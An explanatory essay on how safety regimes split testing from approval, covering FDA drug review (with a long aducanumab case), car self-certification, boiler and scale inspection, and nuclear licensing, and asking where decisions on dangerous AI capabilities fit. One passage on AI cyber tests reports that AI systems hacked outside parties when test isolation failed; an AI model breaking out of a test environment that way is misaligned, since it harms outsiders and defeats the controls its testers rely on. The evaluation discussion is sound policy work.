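# Testing and Approving: How Safety Regimes Divide the Two Jobs, and Where AI Capability Decisions Fit

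## The four jobs in a safety regime, and who does them

A safety regime is the set of rules, tests and authorities that governs whether people may sell or use a dangerous product. Regimes differ in who must give permission and when. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars companies from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved an application for it. A car maker needs no such approval. Under a different title of the U.S. Code, the maker itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, fixes a permanent label to it and delivers it to the dealer.

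Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Somebody then has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards or to stay off the market. People who want a public authority to decide often ask for "an FDA for AI". Others want the government to measure the abilities and leave the decision to someone else. Both groups borrow from older industries, which divide testing and deciding less neatly than the slogans suggest.

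Few safety regimes have a government agency that both tests and approves the product, or a tester that only reports a result and leaves the decision to the maker. According to the FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*, the agency's drug center does not test drugs, apart from some limited research. The company runs the tests, and the center's physicians, statisticians and chemists review what it submits. Some over-the-counter medicines are sold without individual approval because they follow published FDA rules on acceptable ingredients, doses and labels. Applicants for a nuclear reactor license also do most of their own testing and analysis, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then reviews. American car makers certify their own cars, but the car regulator writes the standards and can order a recall. A private laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories tests products and also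 decides whether a product, such as a toaster, may carry its mark.

### Setting the line, measuring, judging and acting

It is easier to compare regimes by breaking them into four jobs. Somebody sets the line, which means deciding how much pressure, poison or error is too much. Somebody measures the product. Somebody judges whether the evidence puts the product on the wrong side of the line, and somebody acts on the result, by letting the product through, attaching conditions or keeping it out. The formal finding that a product is on one side of the line is a determination. (Specialists in standards use that word for the examination itself, which causes some confusion.)

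*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the federal measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates testing from the steps that follow it. A laboratory examines samples and reports data. A reviewer then decides whether the data show that the product meets the requirements, and a statement that it does is issued only after that decision. The primer also shows why the choice of standard matters. A standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not ensure that the pot is electrically safe, however careful the laboratory is.

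A kitchen scale does one of the four jobs, which is measuring. Suppose a recipe calls for 500 grams of flour and the scale shows 480. The recipe writer has set the line, and the cook judges that the flour falls short and acts by adding more. Judging hardly looks like a separate job here, because anyone who can read the display will reach the same verdict.

Several bodies share the work of regulating scales used to sell goods by weight. NIST (2026) publishes the technical rules, which are amended through a committee of the NCWM, a standards organization for weights and measures. State and local authorities adopt those rules and give them legal force. The NCWM also runs a program that certifies models of scale. According to the Utah Department of Agriculture and Food's *Scales Used for Commerce in Utah*, a state official or registered technician must also check each individual scale before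 use, even a new one, and a state inspector must examine it and attach an approval label. If the technician has filed a report, the shop may use the scale while it waits for the inspector. The Nebraska Department of Agriculture's *Buying Commercial Scales Online* warns buyers that only the regulator can make a scale legal for trade, although online sellers often advertise scales as "legal for trade" because the model is certified.

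Safety regimes for steam boilers spread the work more widely still. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society, writes the code that governs how boilers and other pressure vessels are built and how much pressure they may hold. Under the boiler rules that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, the tester gradually raises the water pressure to at least one and a half times the maximum working pressure, while keeping the general stress in every part below 90 percent of the level at which the metal begins to deform permanently. The same rules allow the inspector who oversees construction to work for a state, a city, a Canadian province or an insurance company that writes boiler policies.

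The Massachusetts Legislature's *Unlawful operation of boilers* forbids an owner to run a boiler without a certificate from a state department, but it leaves the department almost no choice about issuing one. If the insurer's inspector finds the boiler in safe working order, the department "shall" issue the certificate once it has the fee, and if the inspector finds otherwise, it "shall" withhold it. The judgment about safety is therefore made by an insurance company's employee. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005), a model law for states to copy, gives public officials a larger role. A chief inspector uses the inspection report to determine whether to issue a certificate, and may later suspend or revoke it. A state board may also, at its discretion, permit a vessel of unusual design that cannot meet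 the code, if the user offers evidence of safe construction that the board accepts. So even in a field with detailed rules and physical measurements, officials rely on judgment when a product is too new for the rules to fit it.

Congress set the broad line for drugs by requiring that they be safe and effective. The company measures, and the FDA both judges the evidence and acts on its own judgment. Because it does both, the FDA is a test-and-approve agency, meaning a public body that assesses the safety evidence on a product and also grants or refuses permission to sell or operate it. The term applies regardless of who runs the tests. A testing-only body measures, classifies or reports, and has no power of its own to permit or forbid. NIST is a testing-only body in its work on scales, and its rules bind shopkeepers only where states adopt them.

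### Permission before the sale, and checks after it

Premarket approval bars anyone from selling or using a product until an authority approves it. It applies to new drugs and nuclear reactors. Type approval is a version for mass-produced goods. An authority examines a sample of a model and approves the model, and the maker may then sell every unit that matches. Under the European Union's vehicle regulation, an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle or component meets the legal and technical requirements (EUR-Lex, 2024).

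Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the authority checks afterwards. Carnahan and Phelps note that regulators generally rely on a maker's declaration where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties for selling one are adequate, or where there is a good way of getting it off the market. A faulty car can do serious harm, so the case for self-certifying American cars has to rest on penalties and recalls, and on standards clear enough for a maker to know whether it has met them. The U.S. Code requires each vehicle safety standard to "be stated in objective terms".

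A listing is a private laboratory's statement that samples of a product met a named standard. It is a form of certification, in which somebody independent of both maker and user vouches for the product. According to a table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, the maker, the buyer or an independent laboratory may test a product, but only an independent party may certify it. A laboratory can refuse to list a product but cannot forbid its sale, and how much a refusal hurts the maker depends on who else requires the laboratory's mark. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, is one body that requires it. It recognizes private laboratories to check products used at work, and audits those laboratories.

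Private certifiers can hold more power than that. Carnahan and Phelps describe the American rule that devices with a radio transmitter need a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. This is effectively premarket approval by a private organization, which must also take samples later and test them again.

Such later checks are part of after-sale enforcement, which includes inspections, penalties, recalls and the withdrawal of permission. Test-and-approve agencies also enforce rules after the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates* (2012) divides the FDA's work into a phase before approval and another that lasts as long as the drug is on the market. But for self-certified products, after-sale enforcement provides most of the protection. The compliance office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration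 (NHTSA), the US car regulator, buys cars from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to its statement *OVSC Mission*. A failed test leads to an investigation rather than directly to a recall. The maker may examine the failed car, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. An official then decides whether the evidence of noncompliance is strong enough to proceed.

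### What an AI capability test looks like

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains it on huge amounts of text and other data. The trained model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This generality makes it hard to test. Engineers know what a boiler is for and how it can fail, but a model's abilities emerge from training and nobody lists them all in advance, so testers have to search for them.

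In a typical cyber test, the testers build an isolated network, plant weaknesses in it and hide a file on one of the machines. They tell the model to break in and fetch the file, then record over many attempts how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The isolation sometimes fails, and the model can then harm outsiders, whereas the damage from a boiler that bursts in a pressure test normally stays in the workshop. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside parties during testing.

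A biology test may consist of questions written by specialists about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment failed and how to rescue it. The testers compare the model's score with that of human experts. In a slower and more expensive design, testers give two groups of novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. One group can use the model and the internet, the other only the internet, and the gap between their results is an estimate of how much the model helps. In both fields the result depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to get the model to perform as well as it can.

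A capability line, or capability threshold, is a level of dangerous ability that is supposed to trigger extra safeguards, review or restrictions. For example, the line might be that the model gives substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. If a model crosses the line, the developer might face requirements short of a ban, such as guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft, blocking certain kinds of answer, limiting access to vetted users or delaying the release until those measures are ready. The line in this example describes something that happens in the world, but the test produces a score on a set of questions, so somebody has to judge which score amounts to "substantial help".

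Developers still do much of this work. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, objects that they retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others scrutinize them. This objection applies to the first job at least as much as the second, because a company that lets outsiders run every test may still have chosen what counts as failure.

### Questions to put to every case

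Regimes differ in who pays for testing and inspection. A drug company pays for its own trials, and an American car maker for its own crash tests, but NHTSA pays for the tests it uses to check on the maker. Under the model boiler law, the state neither pays the insurer's inspectors nor charges an inspection fee to owners whose boilers they inspect. An insurer that passes a bad boiler may have to pay for the explosion, which gives it a reason to be strict despite the apparent conflict of interest. A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees has a reputation to protect, but that is a weaker and slower incentive.

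It also matters who may refuse approval and whether the refusal is binding. If a boiler inspector in Massachusetts files an adverse report, the state must withhold the certificate. But when an outside group tests an AI model at the developer's invitation, nobody has to act on an adverse report unless a law or contract requires it.

A regime can pass a dangerous product or hold back a good one, and the people harmed by the first mistake are usually much easier to find than those harmed by the second. Regimes differ in their rules on blame and in whether an error can be corrected. The model boiler law shields inspectors and their employers from damages over a faulty report, unless active negligence during the inspection itself caused the accident. A maker can repair a recalled car and a state can revoke a boiler certificate, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recover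 the copies other people have downloaded.

Finally, is there an agreed reference method, a procedure that two competent laboratories could both follow and expect to get the same answer? Boilers have one, and so do most car standards. NHTSA gives its contractors step-by-step instructions for testing cars against those standards, though it warns makers that passing those tests does not guarantee that a car complies. AI has far fewer such methods. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing center before becoming chief executive of Axiomatic AI, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do, and he wants public, standardized tests to close the gap. Until testers agree on methods, two careful teams can examine the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is without either having made a mistake.

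## How the FDA decides whether a drug may be sold

The FDA gained its power over new drugs after two disasters. The first came in 1937, when a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and sold the mixture without testing it for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

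Under the 1938 law, a company did not have to prove that its drug worked. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the FDA had told the maker of the drug Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims of effectiveness, but let the application take effect because the law allowed the agency to consider only safety.

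The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application by asking for more evidence of safety. Congress strengthened the law in 1962 and also required drugs to be effective, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The government could now refuse a drug for "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would do what its label claimed, as the appeals court explained in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*. The maker of the drug Lutrexin submitted new evidence, but an expert panel found it insufficient, and the FDA moved to withdraw the drug's approval.

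### From the first human trial to the label

Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, a plan for the trial and details of how it makes the drug. Under the U.S. Code, the trial may begin without formal approval 30 days after the FDA receives the submission, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that forbids the trial. The FDA can also impose a hold later, for instance if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants, and must give its reasons in writing.

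The company usually runs its trials in three phases. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses people can tolerate. In phase 2 it treats patients who have the disease, looks for early signs of benefit and chooses a dose. In phase 3 it runs larger trials to confirm the benefit, typically by assigning patients at random to the drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment).

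Before phase 3, the company may ask the FDA to agree on the size and design of the trials, including the endpoint. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, such as survival after two years or a score on a memory test. The two sides put the agreement in writing, and once testing begins, the FDA cannot change it without the company's consent unless the director of the reviewing division identifies a scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. The FDA and the company set much of the standard for approval in these talks, because they have to turn Congress's general requirement that a drug be safe and effective into a specific trial result.

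The company then files its application, with full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label. According to the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, it must report all the investigations it sponsored, so it cannot send only the trials that went well. It also submits data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can rerun the company's analyses and try different ones. FDA physicians look at the benefits and side effects. Inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare their records with the submitted data, and they check the factories because the FDA can refuse a drug for poor manufacturing alone. The company pays a user fee that helps fund the review.

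In difficult cases the FDA asks an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the agency makes the decision. It must refuse the drug if it finds that any of the legal grounds for refusal applies, and approve it otherwise. A company whose drug is refused can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

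The FDA must decide whether a drug is safe and effective under the conditions of use on its label, so the same trials may justify approval for patients with mild disease but not for those with severe disease. After approval, the company must keep records and report side effects, and the FDA may require further trials. The agency can withdraw an approval after notice and a hearing. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately, and may not delegate that power.

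### What reviewers measure and what they judge

The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The definition does not set how large the benefit must be, how many patients a trial needs, or how small the probability of a chance result must be. Reviewers have conventions on some of these points but can depart from them.

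Deciding whether a drug is "safe" also takes judgment, because almost every effective drug harms some patients. In practice, the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients described on the label. Congress requires the agency to use a structured framework for that comparison, but has specified that the framework does not change the criteria for approval.

Trials can measure how many patients died in each group, how far their blood pressure fell and how many had a stroke. Reviewers must judge whether a trial is still adequate if many patients dropped out, whether a small improvement matters to patients, and how many strokes that improvement would justify. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court acknowledged that applying the law's standards for studies calls for "subjective and discretionary judgments".

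### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, divided the FDA's reviewers. It is an antibody that targets amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Researchers had long argued over whether removing the plaques would help patients.

Biogen began two phase 3 trials in 2015, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They had identical designs and enrolled 3,285 patients with early Alzheimer's in 20 countries, and the FDA had agreed to the design and the planned analysis (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023, *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*). Patients received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks. The main endpoint was the change in their score on a dementia scale after 78 weeks. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal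 care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), for a maximum total of 18 (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*).

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. About six months later it announced that the prediction had been wrong for EMERGE. In that trial, patients on placebo had worsened by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35. The difference of 0.39 points meant 22 percent less decline. Its p-value was 0.012, which means that if the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about 12 out of 1,000 trials. In ENGAGE, however, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that brain scans showed less amyloid in both trials.

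One possible explanation was the dose. Biogen had raised the high dose for some patients partway through the trials. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that, because the two trials enrolled at different rates, 29 percent of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22 percent in ENGAGE. ENGAGE patients who had at least 14 high doses also seemed to benefit. But Biogen offered this explanation after seeing the results, and patients who stay on a high dose may differ in other ways from those who do not.

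The FDA's clinical reviewers called EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures, but the agency's statistician Tristan Massie saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", as RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported. They even disagreed about which results were statistically significant. According to the statistical review, the low dose's failure on the main endpoint ended the sequence of permitted tests, so the high dose's good results on three other scales could not count as significant. Dickson and colleagues, who work at a statistical consultancy and side with the clinical reviewers, reply that the plan the FDA had accepted allowed testing of the high dose to continue. Their point about EMERGE is fair, but it doesn't explain the results of ENGAGE.

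The reviewers also read the amyloid data differently. The statisticians found no correlation between how much amyloid a patient lost and how that patient fared. The clinical reviewers found weak correlations among individuals. Dickson and colleagues point to a stronger pattern in the averages for treatment groups, though the high-dose group in ENGAGE did not fit it.

On November 6, 2020, the advisory committee's 11 voting members considered four questions. BioSpace (2020) reported that one member thought EMERGE on its own provided strong evidence of effectiveness, eight disagreed and two were uncertain. No member thought a small earlier trial supported the case; seven voted no and four were uncertain. Five members thought Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, none voted no and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee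 does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. Ten members voted against treating EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of the other evidence, and one was uncertain.

The FDA usually follows such advice, but on June 7, 2021, it approved the drug by a different route, called accelerated approval. This route allows the agency to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood count or a scan that stands in for a benefit to the patient, if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. The company must then run another trial to verify the benefit. Billy Dunn, who headed the agency's neuroscience office, explained the decision in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s Disease* (2021). He wrote that the FDA had substantial evidence that the drug reduced plaque and considered the reduction reasonably likely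 to predict a clinical benefit. He also cited the "tremendous unmet medical need".

Nobody seriously disputed that amyloid had fallen. The dispute was over whether the fall helped patients, which a scan cannot show. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose lost plaque but declined as fast as those on placebo, which gave some reason to think it did not help. The EMERGE result was also open to interpretation. The average difference of 0.39 points was smaller than half a point, the smallest step a clinician can record in any one area, although some patients may have gained more than the average. Patients also had to weigh any gain against the risk of brain swelling and small bleeds.

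Three committee members resigned in protest, and congressional staff then spent 18 months investigating. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, 2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, many of them in a joint working group that analyzed the trial data. FDA staff in the group helped produce evidence they would later have to judge. The agency stopped inviting its statisticians to the group after they raised concerns.

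The FDA and Biogen also wrote a single briefing document for the advisory committee, and the statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's internal review concluded that the joint document was inappropriate given the disagreement among agency staff, but that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment.

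The investigators also found that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months. An internal council gave unfavorable feedback on April 7, 2021, and three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. The advisory committee never had a chance to vote on that option. Biogen had tested the drug only in people with early-stage Alzheimer's, but the first label covered everyone with the disease. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen had until 2030 to report on the trial meant to verify the drug's benefit.

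Biogen never completed that verification. The company had priced the drug, aducanumab, at $56,000 a year, and several hospitals and insurers declined to provide or cover it. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen took the drug off the market in 2024, although the FDA had not found it ineffective. The company cited financial concerns, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020).

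In a later trial, lecanemab, another antibody that targets amyloid, slowed decline by 0.45 points over 18 months, a statistically clear result. This makes Dunn's inference about amyloid more plausible than it looked in 2021, but it does not show that aducanumab worked. Whether a benefit of that size is worth the side effects is a matter of judgment.

### Why companies produce the evidence

Drug companies spend years on trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The law also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The FDA can refuse approval without showing that a drug is harmful if it has "insufficient information" to tell whether the drug is safe. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA must justify withdrawing it, and doctors and patients may already depend on it.

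The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) in response to calls for an "FDA for AI". The paper argues that the FDA's leverage comes from controlling entry to the market and drops sharply once a drug is on sale. It adds that doctors and insurers act as a second check when the agency is too lenient. Aducanumab fits this account well, since Medicare's payment decision limited its use more than anything the FDA did after approving it.

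### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

The FDA can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by keeping a useful one from patients while it waits for more evidence. Its old preference for two successful phase 3 trials guarded against the first error. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that a trial of an inert substance has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of wrongly favoring it. If the FDA requires two independent successes, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

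Requiring two successful trials also makes the second error, rejecting a drug that works, more common. If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The agency would then reject almost one useful drug in five, compared with one in ten if it required a single trial. The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the candidates work, so neither calculation gives that share.

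The FDA has approved drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Prasad and Makary, who were senior FDA officials when they wrote, concede that the agency approved numerous such drugs under the two-trial default. A second trial offers little protection if both trials use a poor comparison or a dubious endpoint.

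The harm from delay is harder to count. Prasad and Makary estimate that one pivotal trial (a main trial that supports approval) costs $30 million to $150 million and that bringing a drug to market takes well over seven years on average, but these figures don't measure lives lost. Their best example of the benefit of speed is the leukemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. National data later showed that mortality fell dramatically as doctors adopted it, so waiting for proof of longer survival would probably have led to more deaths. But the FDA also relied on a surrogate for aducanumab, and it had to make both decisions before it knew how they would turn out.

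### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In a February 2026 article, Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, and Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced that the FDA would by default require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from related drugs. They argued that modern biology provides assurance that once required a second trial. They said the agency could still demand two trials if the first had weaknesses or the drug's mechanism was unclear.

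The law had allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and the FDA already used that freedom widely. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. AJMC noted that the new default matters most for common diseases, because companies developing drugs for cancers and rare diseases were already more likely to need only one trial.

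Aducanumab is an awkward case for the policy. It had a known target and a strong effect on a biological marker, the kinds of supporting evidence Prasad and Makary have in mind. The application would have looked much stronger if Biogen had run only EMERGE, and the drug would probably have failed if it had run only ENGAGE. Having two trials showed the FDA how fragile the result was.

The agency announced this change in a journal article, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) called an opinion piece. Former FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The same month, the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for therapies tailored to individual patients, for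 whom a large trial is rarely possible. In October it promised more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases, according to *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026).

Other changes concern the start of the process. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposed a pilot in which companies would work with research institutions and submit material in stages for a first human trial. The agency formally launched the program in September, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026).

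The FDA is making these changes with fewer people and without a permanent head. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary resigned in 2026, and on November 30 the administration named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, the second person to hold the post temporarily since May (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

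## How nuclear reactors are licensed

The agency that first licensed American nuclear power plants also had the job of promoting them. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three roles. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC was to continue the weapons program, promote private use of atomic energy, and protect the public from radiation.

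These roles soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi-1, a reactor cooled by liquid metal, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's own panel of reactor experts advised that there was too little evidence it could run safely at that site. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the panel's report. Partly because of this dispute, Congress wrote the panel into law in 1957 as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (Nourbakhsh, 2023). In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant in Fermi-1 and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

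Critics in the 1960s charged that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. The Energy Reorganization Act of that year abolished the AEC. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate research agency took over development. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025).

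The Act kept assessment and approval in one agency. NRC staff review the evidence on a reactor, and the agency's five commissioners, or officials acting for them, grant or refuse the license. This makes the NRC a test-and-approve agency like the FDA. Critics of the AEC had objected that it had a stake in approving reactors, not that it both reviewed the evidence and made the decision.

### From application to license

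Under the older procedure, a company needs a permit to build a plant and a separate license to run it. Since 1989, it has also been able to apply for a combined license covering both, or ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a standard design that any later applicant can use. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes these routes, which share most steps.

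The applicant writes a safety analysis report that describes the design and site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent each one or limit the damage. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then study topics ranging from local earthquakes to emergency plans, and send the applicant written questions about claims that lack support. They may also audit the applicant's calculations or run their own computer models of important accidents. The staff set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation report.

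The advisory committee conducts its own review, meets the applicant and the staff, and sends its advice to the commissioners, who don't have to follow it. In a meeting transcript published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the committee said it looks at the reactor's basic safety functions as a whole rather than repeating the staff's check of compliance with detailed rules.

The law requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even if nobody objects. People whose interests the plant might affect can ask to take part and raise specific objections, called contentions. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts usually hears the contentions. The Commission makes the agency's final decision, and a losing party can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

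A combined license lets the NRC make many of its judgments before construction. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out on the finished plant, and the results that count as passing. The Commission authorizes operation only after verifying that the plant has met those criteria. At that stage, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has failed or will fail to meet them. They can't argue then that the criteria should have been stricter.

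### What counts as safe enough

The Atomic Energy Act calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC approves a reactor if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but neither the Act nor the agency defines that phrase numerically. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is safe enough, and it can demand more if it learns of a danger the regulations don't cover. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may consider cost when it evaluates safety improvements beyond that level.

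The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For a typical person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Other accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from other causes.

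Nobody can measure such small risks by counting deaths near a plant, so engineers often use an easier figure, the core damage frequency. This is how often per year of operation they expect a reactor's fuel to overheat badly enough to be damaged. The NRC's benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per year, so 100 reactors running at exactly that level would have about one core damage accident between them every century. The benchmark stands in for the health goals much as a surrogate endpoint stands in for a benefit to patients. Core damage need not kill anyone if the surrounding structures hold the radiation in. The goals guide the NRC's policy, but meeting them is not enough for a plant to get a license.

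### Estimating accidents nobody has seen

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of a rare accident by breaking it into more common failures. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts off the plant's outside electricity. They then draw an event tree, which splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its emergency generators fail to start on 1 in 500 occasions, and when they do, a backup cooling system fails on 1 in 50. These invented figures give the following tree:

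| Emergency generators | Backup cooling | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Core stays cool | 0.0499 |
| Fail | Works | Core stays cool | 0.000098 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.000002 |

The last row is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.02, or one accident in 500,000 years. No plant has run long enough to measure that rate directly, but engineers have plenty of records of power cuts and of generators that failed to start. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences and compares the total with the benchmark.

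Multiplying these figures is valid only if the 1 in 50 is the chance that the backup fails *given* that the generators have already failed. If a flood can disable both systems, that chance might be 1 in 2. The same sequence would then lead to core damage once in 20,000 years, 25 times as often. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 caused this kind of shared failure when it flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment together.

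An event tree also contains only the events that analysts thought to include. In 1975 a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen produced the first full assessment of this kind for American power reactors. Reviewers in 1978 endorsed its methods but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The following year, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. An event tree that covered only whether the pumps start would not include the possibility of an operator turning them down.

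The NRC therefore uses the figure alongside engineering rules that don't depend on it. Designers must provide several layers of protection, and must usually show that the plant can survive an accident even if one important component also fails. Risk assessment is most useful for comparing parts of a design. It can show, for example, that one valve accounts for most of the danger. The role of risk assessment is growing. In a letter published by the NRC, the advisory committee accepted the construction application for a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first power reactor to use a newer method that relies more on risk assessment to identify what matters most for safety.

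### The NuScale review

NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor, and NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020. Up to 12 of these reactors, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, would sit in a shared pool of water. The design has no pumps to push water through the core, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks to replace it. In an accident, valves would open and let steam into a steel vessel around the reactor. The steam would condense on the vessel's cold wall and run back to the core. NuScale argued that this would keep the fuel cool without electricity or operator action. Since no such reactor existed, the company tested the idea on an electrically heated scale model.

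In its risk assessment, NuScale estimated the core damage frequency from faults inside the plant at about 3 in 10 billion per reactor-year, more than 300,000 times below the NRC's benchmark. Reviewers still spent years on the design. An estimate that low depends heavily on whether the analysts overlooked anything, and much of the review was a search for possible omissions.

One dispute concerned a small valve that keeps the emergency valves from opening while the pressure is too high. Under the usual rule, NuScale's safety analysis would have had to assume that this valve might fail at the worst moment. The staff referred the question to the commissioners, who decided in 2019 that the analysis did not have to assume this. They were deciding how severe a test the design had to pass, so testing could not have settled the question.

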